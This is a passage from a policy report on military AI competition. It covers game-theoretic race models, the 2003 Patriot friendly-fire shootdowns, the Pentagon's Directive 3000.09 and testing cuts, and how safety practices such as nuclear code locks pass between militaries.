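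*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this kind of pressure. The model was designed for teams of AI developers, but it also works for two rival states.

Each state has a level of capability and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1. Safety slows a state down, so its score in the race is its capability minus its safety. The state with the higher score wins and deploys the technology, and the winner's *s* is the chance that it avoids a disaster. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, where *e* stands for enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to both. At *e* = 0, a state does not care who wins, and at *e* = 1, it considers a rival's safe victory as bad as a disaster.

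Suppose both states know each other's capability, and the leader is ahead by *D*. The follower can compete or concede:

- To compete, it has to make up the gap by accepting less safety than the leader. It wins if its safety is just below *s* − *D*, so competing is worth about *s* − *D*.
- If it concedes, the leader wins and avoids a disaster with probability *s*. Conceding is therefore worth *s*(1 − *e*).

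The follower is indifferent when *s* − *D* = *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* = *D*/*e*. If the leader chooses more safety than this, the follower will undercut it and win. If the leader chooses less, it takes extra risk in a race it would have won anyway. The leader therefore chooses *s* = *D*/*e*, up to a maximum of 1.

If the enmity between two sides, *e*, is 0.8, each values a safe win by its rival at 0.2, compared with 1 for its own. A leader that is ahead by 0.4 in capability then chooses a safety level, *s*, of 0.5, which is also the chance of avoiding disaster. To overtake it, the follower would have to cut its own safety level to just under 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1, for an expected payoff of about 0.1. Conceding is worth 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the follower has no reason to compete. If the lead shrinks to 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.125, and the chance of disaster rises from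 50 percent to 87.5 percent. With a lead of 0.8 or more, the leader can be completely safe.

Nobody can measure enmity or put a military's safety and capability on the same scale, so these numbers are not forecasts. The useful result is that the leader's safety depends on the size of its lead rather than on how capable it is, so a challenger can make the leader reckless by improving.

### What rivals know about each other

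Armstrong and his co-authors also found that the danger can increase when states know more about capabilities. They compared three situations: no state knows anyone's capability, including its own; each state knows only its own; and every state knows everyone's. The table applies their formulas to two states with *e* = 0.8. Each state's capability is drawn at random from between 0 and 1, or from between 0 and 2. The wider range makes capability matter more relative to cutting corners.

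| What states know | Chance of disaster, capability 0 to 1 | Chance of disaster, capability 0 to 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 38% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 63% | 27% |
| Both capabilities | 59% | 35% |

Complete ignorance is the safest situation because no state can tell that it is weak or that the race is close. But a military knows something about its own forces, so the comparison between the other two situations matters more. When states know only their own capability, weak states take the biggest risks, so the winner will have taken very large risks only if both states are weak. When they know both capabilities, a close race is dangerous even between two strong states.

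In the model, the state with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, let the weaker state win sometimes. In their version, if a small lead almost guarantees victory, the race is more dangerous when states know each other's capabilities than when each knows only its own. Otherwise, openness about capabilities usually reduces the danger, because states compete less when they discover a wide gap and gain little by cutting corners when they discover a narrow one. A small lead in one military use of AI is unlikely to decide a war, so this version suggests that openness would more often reduce race pressure than increase it.

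### When the laggard takes the risks

In Armstrong and his co-authors' model, the race happens all at once. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two states that learn about a technology over time. At each stage, a state can deploy the most powerful version it can build, deploy a weaker version it understands better, or wait.

The laggard waits if enmity is moderate or if it is too far behind to have much chance of winning. In that case, catching up makes the race more dangerous. If enmity is high and the laggard is capable enough to win, it gambles by deploying a system it does not fully understand. The leader may respond by deploying early too, hoping to end the race before the laggard causes a disaster. In this second case, catching up makes the race safer, because the former laggard has a good chance of winning with a version it understands.

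The two models give different results for an even race. In *Racing to the Precipice*, a lead of zero means no safety. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a tie can be safer than a small gap, because states that keep learning can improve their chances by waiting as well as by taking risks. The second model's assumption seems more realistic, since militaries do keep learning.

Stafford and colleagues also show how a safety improvement can backfire. In one of their examples, where enmity between the two states is fairly low, neither state uses the most powerful version it can build when each attempt carries more than about a 20 percent chance of disaster. Both always use it when the chance is below about 17 percent, so a modest improvement in safety could lead states to deploy a system they would otherwise not have used.

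In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave in a race like this. They paired 338 participants and had them choose between safe and unsafe development for at least five rounds. A safe choice moved a player forward one step, while an unsafe one moved the player 1.5 steps and paid more. But unsafe choices raised the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group.

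Players made unsafe choices about as often when the maximum risk was 90 percent as when it was 60 percent, contrary to what Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted. The players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. The best predictor was the opponent's last move, with players more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. Players who were behind also tended to take more risks, but this result was weaker than the paper's title suggests, as it was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. The researchers looked for these patterns after their original predictions had failed, so another experiment needs to confirm them.

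*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models a race between AI companies in which expectations can matter as much as position. In one stable outcome, the follower always races, while the leader stops once it is far enough ahead and waits for safety research or its rival to catch up. But it can also be stable for both companies to race without stopping, even if safety research advances almost as fast as the technology. Making AI safer might therefore not end a race if each side expects the other to continue.

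### How well the models fit military AI

In the models by Armstrong's and Stafford's teams, the race ends when somebody wins. Military adoption has no such end point, since a force that falls behind this year can catch up later. RAND, an American research organization, compares national competition in AI to a pentathlon whose five events are advancing the technology, using it for military power, adopting it across the economy, dominating the global market and managing its risks. Without a decisive victory to win or lose, a military has less reason to take desperate risks, but the pressure to race may never end.

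The models also usually assume that a disaster hurts both sides equally. But when military AI fails, it often hurts its user first, for example if a drone attacks the troops who launched it. This gives a military its own reason to test. Stafford and his co-authors found that their main results hold even when accidents harm only the state that causes them, except that the leader no longer has to hurry to prevent the laggard's disaster. In the experiment, too, players took large risks even though only they would suffer. Some failures would still endanger both sides, for example if a faulty warning system led one nuclear power to believe that another was attacking.

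Rivals can also counter a technology without copying it, as China did when it built missiles to attack carriers. A good countermeasure reduces the loss from a rival's success, which lowers *e*. If *e* falls from 0.8 to 0.4, a lead of 0.1 allows *s* = 0.25 instead of 0.125. But some countermeasures are themselves dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) suggests that weaker states might be tempted to automate nuclear decisions if they were losing ground. The Soviet Union's "dead hand" system is a precedent for automating a launch.

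The models' least realistic assumption is probably that a state can always move faster by giving up safety. Skipping tests lets a military field a drone sooner, but it does not speed up retraining officers or redesigning units, which are the slowest parts of adoption. Testing is only one of the eight barriers that Steckler found in the US military. A military that is behind because of its promotion system would gain little by cutting its testing staff, though it might do so anyway because that is easier than changing the promotion system.

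### A growing lead, a shrinking lead and a divided one

In both models, a military far ahead of the others can be more cautious, and followers far behind take fewer risks. The history of precision strike fits the prediction about followers, since states with much stronger rivals competed less. The United States today fits the prediction about leaders less well. It is ahead of China in the military uses of AI where there is enough evidence to compare the two, yet Hegseth has ordered it to move faster. He may think the lead is fragile, because Chinese models are only months behind American ones. He may also want a bigger lead than he needs. Leaders in *Racing to the Precipice* don't do this, because they take only as much risk as they need to win.

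As challengers close in, the leader can take less time for safety without losing its lead, and a hostile challenger may become more willing to take risks as its chances improve. The riskiest time may therefore be when the gap is small but not yet closed. If China takes the lead in military drones, the United States will become the capable challenger with a strong reason to catch up, and concern about recklessness should apply to the Pentagon as much as to the PLA.

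Different militaries could also lead in different uses of AI. The United States leads in targeting software, China has the factories to lead in drones, and Russia may have gone furthest in removing the pilot. Every military could then cite some gap as a reason to hurry. *AI and Arms Races*, from the think tank CEPA, warns that there are so many statistics that "an artful selection can present whatever story one wants".

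On the other hand, a military that leads in one use can better tolerate being behind in another, which lowers *e*. A divided lead should therefore make race pressure more widespread but less intense. The exception would be a use that leaders think could decide a war by itself. Some analysts worry that AI could find an enemy's submarines and mobile missile launchers, leaving the enemy unable to retaliate against a nuclear attack. The political scientist James Fearon, whom Rendall and colleagues cite, argues that countermeasures could prevent this.

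### Misjudging the gap

States respond to the gap they believe exists, which may not be the real one. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were producing missiles "like sausages", and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. In 1961 the United States, which had 40 intercontinental missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Emery-Xu and colleagues use this as an example of a state racing because it wrongly thinks it is behind. But the United States had more than 1,000 of these missiles by 1965, most of them built after it learned the truth, so the mistake may have helped start the build-up but does not explain why it continued.

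Fear of a German atomic bomb had a similar effect during the Second World War. Albert Einstein later said that he would have done nothing for the American bomb if he had known that Germany would fail. Accurate news can also start a race. Before the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik in October 1957, President Eisenhower had underestimated Soviet progress and given the American programme low priority. The launch showed that the Soviets were ahead. The United States tried to launch its own satellite in December and failed, then succeeded in January.

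Military AI is even harder to judge than missiles or satellites. Rendall and his co-authors point out that nobody can count it the way they count aircraft, and that tests of its abilities are imprecise.

The formula from *Racing to the Precipice* gives a rough idea of how much a leader loses by misjudging its lead. Suppose *e* = 0.8. If the leader believes its lead is 0.1 when it is really 0.4, it chooses a safety level of 0.125 when it could have won with 0.5, so its expected value falls from 0.5 to 0.125. If it believes its lead is 0.4 when it is really 0.1, it chooses 0.5, and a follower that knows the true lead wins with a safety level just below 0.4. The leader's expected value is then about 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, compared with 0.125 if it had known its true lead.

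With these numbers, the leader loses far more by overestimating its rival than by underestimating it. This result depends on treating a disaster as a total loss, so it applies less to ordinary drones than to systems that could start a nuclear war. Still, it is a reason to doubt the common view that assuming the worst about a rival is cautious.

### Is this an arms race?

In 2015 a group of AI and robotics researchers warned that if any major power pushed ahead with AI weapons, "a global arms race is virtually inevitable". Paul Scharre disputed the arms race label in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (2021). As Kempkey and her co-authors summarize his argument, AI is a general-purpose technology that can't be counted like warheads, and military spending on it is growing far more slowly than it would in a real arms race. He thinks the competition looks more like an ordinary security dilemma.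 In a later 80,000 Hours interview, which Rodriguez summarizes, Scharre said AI makes up only about 1 percent of the US defence budget.

The budget figure probably understates the military effort, because technology companies have paid for much of the AI that the Pentagon uses. There could also be a race in one kind of weapon that an overall figure doesn't show. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), a literature review, finds that scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole but agree that the competition could include an arms race in military applications. Such a race could plausibly involve drones, since countries are buying them because of what they have seen in Ukraine.

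The term matters because people may act on it. Scharre warned that militaries that believe they are in an arms race could cut corners on testing, even if they are wrong. Rendall and his co-authors see a similar danger in the belief that China is racing the United States to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They doubt that China is racing, and they cite the scholar Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who attributes this belief almost entirely to people and organizations associated with the United States. They also note that the American government has loosened controls on advanced chip sales to China, which a country determined to win such a race would be unlikely to do. But if American leaders keep talking about a race, China may decide it has to join one.

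Their argument applies less to military adoption, because a country can compete hard over drones and targeting without trying to build superintelligence. China's armed forces openly plan for "intelligentized" warfare and are buying AI to prepare for it.

Research on whether arms races lead to war is also divided. Emery-Xu et al. cite a 1997 study finding that most arms races were associated with a higher chance of conflict, but that races between bitter rivals or involving nuclear weapons were not. Kempkey et al. cite a 2011 study finding that arms races were most dangerous between existing rivals. The United States and China are rivals with nuclear weapons, so the two studies conflict on the case that matters most.

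### Speed as deterrence

Hegseth has said that military AI "is going to be a race" and that "speed wins", according to the law and national security publication Lawfare. The best argument for moving fast is that a strong lead prevents war. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025), which disputes this argument, traces it to the political scientist A.F.K. Organski. He thought a much stronger state does not need to fight to get what it wants, and a weaker one would be foolish to attack it. If he was right, a country that delays its weapons for extra safety checks could make an attack more likely.

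Some advocates of speed also care about safety. In 2024 the writer Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States should race to superintelligence because "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver". He reasoned that the country could use part of its lead to make the technology safe. *Racing to the Precipice* supports this reasoning up to a point, because a bigger lead allows the leader to take more safety precautions.

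Rendall and his co-authors doubt that this plan would work. The United States might lose the race, or China might attack to stop it from winning. A winner might never use its lead for safety, and they see little sign that the Trump administration would. Above all, they fear that a country rushing to win could lose control of a superintelligent system.

Militaries that are adopting today's AI face a smaller version of the same choice. Chatbots and drone guidance modules are unlikely to make them lose control of the world, so the strongest argument against racing applies only weakly. But the deterrence argument for racing is also weaker, because a lead deters only rivals who know about it. The United States and the Soviet Union could show their strength by testing hydrogen bombs. A military with better targeting software has no equally obvious way to show its lead, and revealing how the software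 works could help an enemy fool it. If the two sides are close, a demonstration might also encourage the rival to speed up, as Sputnik did.

Deterrence is the most persuasive reason to adopt AI quickly when an attack is likely soon and the new system would clearly help to stop it. Ukraine cannot wait years for perfect drones. A peacetime military can often move faster without testing less, for example by fixing its data or buying equipment through fewer offices. But its rivals will probably notice the faster deployment more easily than the careful testing behind it, and may feel pressure to hurry.

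## Whether faster adoption makes military AI less safe

Haste can make a weapon more dangerous, since it shortens testing and review and puts equipment into the hands of people who have not trained with it. But an unreliable weapon can also take longer to adopt, because engineers have to redo the work or commanders refuse to use it. The race models leave out this delay, because they assume that a military can always gain speed by giving up safety.

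Shorter testing does the most harm when a fault is rare. Suppose a drone attacks the wrong target once in every 1,000 flights. A trial of 100 flights would miss the problem about 90 percent of the time, and testers would need about 3,000 flights for a 95 percent chance of seeing it. Few peacetime programmes can afford that many, but an army that uses drones on Ukraine's scale could fly 3,000 in a day. Heavy use can therefore reveal faults that no reasonable trial would find, if somebody notices them.

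Haste has caused harm in the American military before. Steckler cites the M-16 rifle, which was rushed to Vietnam and often failed when marines used it, and the untested body armour that the Army issued in the early 2000s. Rushing can also cause delays. The Pentagon ordered the THAAD missile-defence system in 1992, but its tests failed for years, which the manufacturer blamed on rushed development and poor quality control. The first system did not enter service until 2008.

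There is less evidence that distrust slows adoption. *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026) argues that operators learn to distrust a model whose weaknesses nobody has mapped, and then work around it. The warship captain who put off an AI update while fighting the Houthis is only one example, and that captain was unsure about the software rather than aware of a fault. The paper also warns that staff may trust language models too much because the models write fluently and give precise coordinates, and distrust can't protect people from an unsafe system that operators trust.

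### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The Patriot is an American air-defence system. Its computer tracks objects on radar, classifies them by how they fly and can launch missiles automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three airmen.

The first was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait in the early hours of 23 March. The British military's inquiry, which published its findings in 2004, described a chain of failures:

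1. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. The crew had no direct link to headquarters and could not see the wider picture of the airspace.
2. The computer classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. Its criteria covered missiles from all over the world and not just those that Iraq might have.
3. The battery sent an electronic request for identification. The Tornado did not answer, probably because its equipment had lost power. A second, simpler type of identification could not help because the battery did not have the codes.
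4. The crew had about a minute to decide. Their training had dealt with generic threats and had paid little attention to false alarms. They believed the missile was coming for them, and they fired.

On 24 March, an American F-16 pilot fired a missile at a radar after receiving a warning that it had locked onto the aircraft. The radar turned out to be part of a Patriot system, and nobody was hurt.

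On 2 April a Patriot battery killed Lieutenant Nathan White, a US Navy pilot flying an F/A-18. According to Paul Scharre's 2018 book *Army of None*, crews had been keeping their launchers on standby as a precaution since the loss of the Tornado. When a false track that looked like a ballistic missile appeared on radar, an officer ordered the launchers to be ready. The officer did not order anyone to fire, but the battery was in automatic mode, so it fired once the launchers were ready.

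A human crew decided to fire at the Tornado, although people often cite these deaths as a reason to keep a human in the loop. The crew's approval added little protection because its only information came from the computer that had made the mistake. In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, found that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. The board recommended giving operators more control.

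The shootdowns are weaker evidence about fast adoption. The Patriot had entered service in the 1980s, so its adoption was not rushed, although the missing communications equipment suggests that its deployment was. The coalition flew about 41,000 sorties in the war, or one shootdown for every 20,000, and no exercise would be large enough to measure a risk that small. But exercises had already exposed the problems with electronic identification, according to the Defense Science Board, and the military had not fixed them, so more years in service do not necessarily make a weapon safer.

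### How naval aviation became safer

The US Navy did learn from its accidents. *Human Error Mishap Causation in Naval Aviation* (Alkov, 1987) reports that the Navy lost almost 18 aircraft in accidents per 100,000 flight hours in the mid-1950s, when it was still learning to operate jets, and about 3.5 by 1987.

Alkov credits better aircraft design, maintenance and training, but does not say how much each contributed. *How US Navy tries to stem air crash rate* (Christian Science Monitor, 1980) adds that the angled deck, the steam catapult and the mirror landing system had "by general agreement" made carrier flying safer. These inventions also let carriers operate heavier and faster jets, so the Navy did not have to choose between safety and adoption.

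The new decks cannot explain the whole improvement, because the Navy also flew many aircraft from land. Its other changes included NATOPS, a programme begun in 1961 that gave crews standard procedures for each type of aircraft.

Crashes in the late 1970s suggest that safety depended heavily on people. Between November 1979 and February 1980, one Navy air station in Washington state lost nine aircraft and 14 crewmen. The head of the Navy attributed more than half of these accidents to personnel errors. Fuel cuts had reduced flying since 1977, and John Lehman, a former arms-control official, believed the lack of practice contributed to the Navy's crashes. Clarence Robinson, an editor at *Aviation Week*, doubted that explanation and blamed the departure of experienced pilots and mechanics. Both explanations imply that a military can lose the skill to fly safely even if its aircraft are safe.

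AI may not become safer in the way naval aviation did. A missing aircraft is hard to overlook, and investigators can study the wreckage. But if targeting software picks the wrong building and a missile hits it, staff may record a successful strike. Language models also change every few months, so lessons about one version may not apply to the next. Reducing aircraft losses took the Navy about thirty years, and many people died during that time.

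### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The United States tries to find faults in autonomous weapons before it uses them. The Department of Defense set out the main rules in Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. Designers must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment" in decisions to use force, but a person does not have to approve each target. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) notes that the United States does not ban autonomous weapons, and that what counts as "appropriate" can vary with the weapon and the situation.

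Testers must check that a weapon works in realistic conditions against an enemy that adapts. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must stop or ask an operator for instructions. Operators must be able to understand what it is doing and know how to switch it off. Three senior officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development, and three must approve it again before it enters service. If developers later make a substantial change, such as a new algorithm or a new kind of target, the weapon must go through the senior review again.

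Many systems are exempt from the senior review, including weapons that attack only targets a person has selected, and supervised systems that defend bases or crewed ships against fast attacks. A Patriot battery protecting a base from missiles seems to qualify, although it would still need ordinary testing. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons or to software that is not part of a weapon, so it probably does not cover targeting systems such as Maven. The deputy secretary of defence can also waive the senior review for an "urgent military need", but must now tell Congress.

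The categories depend on how the military intends to use a weapon as well as on what it can do. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, points to continuing disagreement over what counts as autonomous. A drone that can choose its own targets could avoid the senior review if the military intended for a person always to choose them. If jamming then cut the link to that person, the military would face strong pressure to let the drone choose targets itself, an ability the reviewers had not examined.

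Nobody outside the government can judge how well the reviews work. DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023) reports that officials repeatedly declined to say which weapons had gone through review.

#### The 2026 revision

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the new version every year. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which contains the order, calls for removing "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and for rigorous testing. No updated version of the directive appears to have become public by early December.

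A week later Senator Ruben Gallego wrote to Hegseth that a hurried rewrite could lead to friendly fire and civilian deaths. Gallego (2026) also warned that American forces depend on bases in other countries, and that a government might expel them after an autonomous weapon killed its citizens. An enemy could try to cause such an accident by fooling a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly.

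Kane and Chaudhry complain that the memorandum did not make any office responsible for ensuring that AI is safe. That is a little unfair, since the memorandum gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to write standard testing methods. Kane and Chaudhry's objection that it did not direct any money to the work is stronger.

### Fewer testers for more systems

The Pentagon has cut its testing capacity while speeding up AI adoption. A May 2025 memorandum cut its testing office's staff by nearly 74 percent and the office's budget by 80 percent, according to Steckler. A year later, the department went from allowing one company to supply AI models for its most secret networks to allowing eight. Kane and Chaudhry say it did not add evaluators to match.

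The Pentagon office that oversees responsible AI has also struggled. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, found that the responsible-AI office had filled three of its ten posts as of February 2026. The Pentagon's responsible-AI plan had 64 tasks, 29 of which were incomplete by April. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the plan's coordinating council did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials attributed this to other priorities, including guidance for generative AI.

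Empty posts make it less likely that somebody will catch a problem before soldiers depend on a system. They do not prove that any particular system is unsafe, because the services also do their own testing.

Advocates of speed reasonably complain that testing takes time and money. Steckler cites a RAND estimate that testing accounts for 21 percent of the cost of developing fixed-wing aircraft and 15 percent for guided weapons. Long testing can also fail to prevent accidents. The Fire Scout helicopter went through six years of development and assessment, but a series of accidents still grounded the fleet for months in 2020.

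Steckler wants the Pentagon to modernize testing instead of removing it. A new fighter jet may need years of evaluation, while soldiers can test a cheap drone in the field and send it back for quick changes. He also wants clear minimum requirements, human authority over the use of force, and more money for test ranges and red-teaming, in which people attack a system to find its weaknesses. Testing also needs to be realistic. The initial testing of the Switchblade drones that the Pentagon bought through Replicator was too limited to prepare them for Russian jamming, and they performed poorly in Ukraine.

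The GAO has also argued that better testing can save time. It made 13 recommendations for updating the Pentagon's testing so that troops could get weapons sooner, according to *Pentagon Must Boost Testing for Weapons, Warfighting Capabilities* (2025). Some of these improvements need people and equipment, so the 2025 cuts are hard to defend as modernization.

### Testing and approval in Ukraine, Israel and China

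Ukraine has shortened its testing and approval of uncrewed systems from one or two years before the 2022 invasion to as little as two weeks. A soldier told Steckler, "If something goes bad, we simply stop using it." This makes sense for a cheap drone that usually fails by missing, but less so for a weapon that might choose its own target, because retiring it afterwards would not undo an attack on civilians or friendly troops. Ukraine still relies mainly on human pilots, partly because they outperform the available autonomous systems, and it trained more than 50,000 pilots in 2025.

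Most of what is known about Israel's practice comes from testimony that the Israeli military disputes. In 2024, intelligence officers told +972 and Local Call that the military had approved wide use of Lavender after staff checked a sample of several hundred names and found it about 90 percent accurate. One source said he spent about 20 seconds on each target. At that accuracy, a list of 10,000 people would include about 1,000 mistakes, and a 20-second check would probably miss most of them. The military says that analysts must examine each target independently. If the testimony is accurate, Israel tested Lavender and had people approve its targets, but set a low standard for both.

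China's practice is the hardest to assess. Its general rules on testing military equipment took effect in 2022, but it has published no equivalent of Directive 3000.09, which sets out who must approve an autonomous weapon. The White House memorandum claims, without giving evidence, that America's competitors use AI with "little regard for appropriate human oversight". The Communist Party's wish for control could make it cautious about weapons that act alone, but could also make decision-support software attractive.

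These differences correspond only loosely to the speed of adoption. Ukraine approves drones far faster than the United States does but keeps pilots in charge of most of them.

### What would prove that speed caused harm

People may cite the Minab school strike as proof that faster adoption makes military AI less safe. During the 2026 war with Iran, an airstrike on the school killed more than 175 children and teachers, and Steckler says it is under formal investigation. An old map or a careless analyst could cause the same disaster without any AI. To blame hasty adoption, investigators would have to show that AI helped to select or check the target, that it made or missed the mistake, and that a test or review the military had skipped would probably have caught it.

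A pattern across many systems would be more convincing than a single case. Researchers would need to compare similar systems that went through fast and slow approval, and count failures per flight, strike or recommendation, as the Navy counts accidents per flight hour. They would have to allow for where each system was used, because militaries tend to hurry equipment to the most dangerous places, where accidents are more likely anyway. Researchers would also have to count the soldiers who died waiting for equipment that was still in testing.

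Almost none of this information is public, though Congress may eventually get some of it. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that a Senate committee approved a defence bill in 2026 with new rules on autonomous weapons. According to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the bill would require the Pentagon to report incidents involving these weapons and to share details of its safety testing. Incident reports would be most useful if they included near misses and the number of times each system was used, because an accident rate can't be calculated from the number of accidents alone.

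## How safety practices pass from one military to another

If one military works out how to use AI safely, others may not follow. Many people expect the first or most successful adopter to set the standard. Nuclear weapons are a good test of this idea because the United States built them first, had by far the most experience with them, and wanted even its enemies to copy some of its precautions.

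### Rivals: coded locks on nuclear weapons

A permissive action link is a coded lock that keeps a nuclear weapon from arming until someone enters the right code. The United States was the first country to have nuclear weapons, but it had them for about 17 years before it ordered these locks. The push for them began when members of Congress visited Europe around 1960 and found American bombs on allied aircraft, with little more than an American sentry to stop the pilots from leaving with them. In June 1962, President Kennedy ordered locks for the weapons in Europe.

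The early locks had codes of only a few digits, and a skilled person with enough time could probably have got around them. Later ones use six or twelve digits and shut down after a few wrong tries. If a six-digit lock allows five tries, a thief who guesses has a 1 in 200,000 chance of opening it. Engineers also moved the lock deep inside the weapon, so anyone who tries to bypass it will probably ruin the weapon.

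Kennedy's officials wanted the Soviet Union to have locks on its nuclear weapons too, since an unauthorized Soviet launch would kill Americans. In December 1962 John McNaughton, the Pentagon's general counsel, described the American locks in a public speech, partly so that the Soviets would hear about them. The United States risked very little by doing this, because knowing that a rival's bombs have locks does not help anyone open them.

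Later attempts to share nuclear safety technology were harder. Jeffrey Ding's *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024) compares American dealings with the Soviet Union, Russia, China and Pakistan, and concludes that the difficulty of sharing depends heavily on how complex the technology is. A government can pass on a simple idea, such as putting a coded lock on a bomb, by announcing it. A modern lock also requires tacit knowledge, which engineers pick up by working together and can't fully write down. To share that knowledge, scientists from both countries have to meet often and talk frankly about their weapons, which secrecy rules are meant to prevent.

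The exchange with Russia was the most successful of the later cases. For about a decade from 1994, American and Russian weapons scientists visited each other's laboratories and worked together on storing and monitoring nuclear material. A similar exchange with China also began in 1994 but ended in 1999 after a congressional report accused China of stealing American weapon designs.

David Sanger and William Broad reported in the New York Times in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 on training and equipment, such as night-vision goggles, to help Pakistan guard its nuclear weapons. But it did not share the locks it used on its own weapons. American officials worried that sharing them might break the law and reveal how American weapons worked, while Pakistani officials suspected that an American lock might contain a hidden switch for disabling their bombs.

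Four relationships are too few to separate the effects of close contact from those of good political relations. Russia in the 1990s was poor, relatively friendly and eager for American help, so its scientists might have gained a lot from the exchange even if the technology had been simpler. But the Chinese case suggests that contact matters on its own, because the exchange had been working until the spying scandal made it politically impossible.

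AI safety practices probably divide in a similar way. The United States could tell China that American drones stop attacking when they lose contact for a set time, and China could copy the rule without any help. Good methods for testing a targeting model are harder to share, like the design of a modern lock. Testers need to know which tricks fool the model, and explaining those tricks to a rival would show the rival how to fool it. A rival that accepted American testing software would also have to worry that it had hidden functions.

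Even close allies can reject the leading military's precautions. The BBC's Newsnight reported in 2007 that until 1998 the Royal Air Force had secured its nuclear bombs with a key much like one for a bicycle lock, and that British submarine crews could fire their missiles without a code from London. The Royal Navy had objected that code locks would imply distrust of its officers. The US Navy also kept code locks off its missile submarines for decades.

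A military can also install a safety device and then defeat its purpose. Bruce Blair, a former American missile officer, said that until 1977 the US Air Force set the codes that unlocked its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros to avoid delaying a launch. The Air Force denies this. If Blair was right, a foreign inspector who confirmed that the locks existed would have learned almost nothing about how safe the missiles were.

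### Alliances: shared principles and slow certification

Allies keep fewer secrets from one another, and they need their equipment to work together. In 2021 NATO adopted six principles for using AI: lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, and bias mitigation. Governability includes the ability to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The list closely resembles the five principles the Pentagon adopted in February 2020, so in this case the strongest military did set the standard, at least in written policy.

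It is harder to turn the principles into tests that a system can fail. NATO created a Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board in October 2022. At its first meeting, in February 2023, the board began work on a certification standard meant to help companies and armed forces check new projects against the principles, and it expected to finish by the end of that year. NATO's revised AI strategy of July 2024 still listed an alliance-wide testing and evaluation system as something its members needed to build.

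NATO bought software much faster, acquiring a version of Palantir's Maven Smart System for its operational headquarters in March 2025, six months after setting out what it needed. Allied staff will therefore learn an American way of working. But each country still has to teach its analysts how long to spend checking each target and what share of targets a careful analyst ought to reject, because the software does not determine either.

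The United States has the most leverage in NATO because it supplies so much of the equipment and intelligence. An ally that wants to connect its drones to a shared network has to accept the network's technical rules, which could include safety requirements such as logging every recommendation an AI system makes. But NATO decides by consensus and relies on each member to carry out its decisions. An ally that skips a safety test faces no penalty, and its partners may never find out.

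One advantage of written standards is that they can outlast their author's enthusiasm. In his January 2026 strategy, Hegseth dismissed earlier thinking about responsible AI as "utopian idealism", but this did not change NATO's principles. European members can still use them to write contracts and train officers.

### Exports: limits that come with the weapon

A seller can build a safety practice into a weapon so that it works whether or not the buyer agrees with it. In December 2022 the Wall Street Journal reported that the United States had secretly altered the HIMARS rocket launchers it gave Ukraine so that they could not fire long-range missiles into Russia. That limit was meant to avoid escalation rather than accidents, but a seller could use the same method to make a drone return home when it loses its signal or to prevent it from attacking outside a set area.

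American arms sales usually include training, manuals and spare parts, and the buyer has to let American officials check how it stores and uses the most sensitive items. Spare parts and software updates give the seller leverage for years after the sale, especially over buyers who have no other supplier.

Most buyers can turn to another seller. For years the United States refused to sell armed drones to several Middle Eastern countries, which bought Chinese models instead. Jordan was so disappointed with its Chinese drones that it put them up for sale in 2019, so a strict seller has some protection against losing buyers if its products are better. But the United States loosened its export rules for large drones in 2020 and again in 2025, partly to win back customers. Competition between sellers can weaken safety conditions, as competition between militaries can.

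Exports can also spread weapons with few limits. In the 1990s Israel sold China the Harpy, a drone that circles over an area and dives into enemy radars without human approval. When China sent its Harpys back for an upgrade in 2004, the United States pressed Israel not to do the work, but China had already owned the drones for years and could study them.

A United Nations panel reported in 2021 that Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones had hunted down retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. It said the drones had a "fire, forget and find" capability, meaning they could attack without a link to an operator. The panel did not establish that any of them had chosen a target alone, and the manufacturer says an operator makes that decision. Either way, Turkey's rules on human control would have had little effect in Libya unless the manufacturer had built them into the drone or the fighters who used it had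 been trained in them.

### Imitation: copying whoever has just fought

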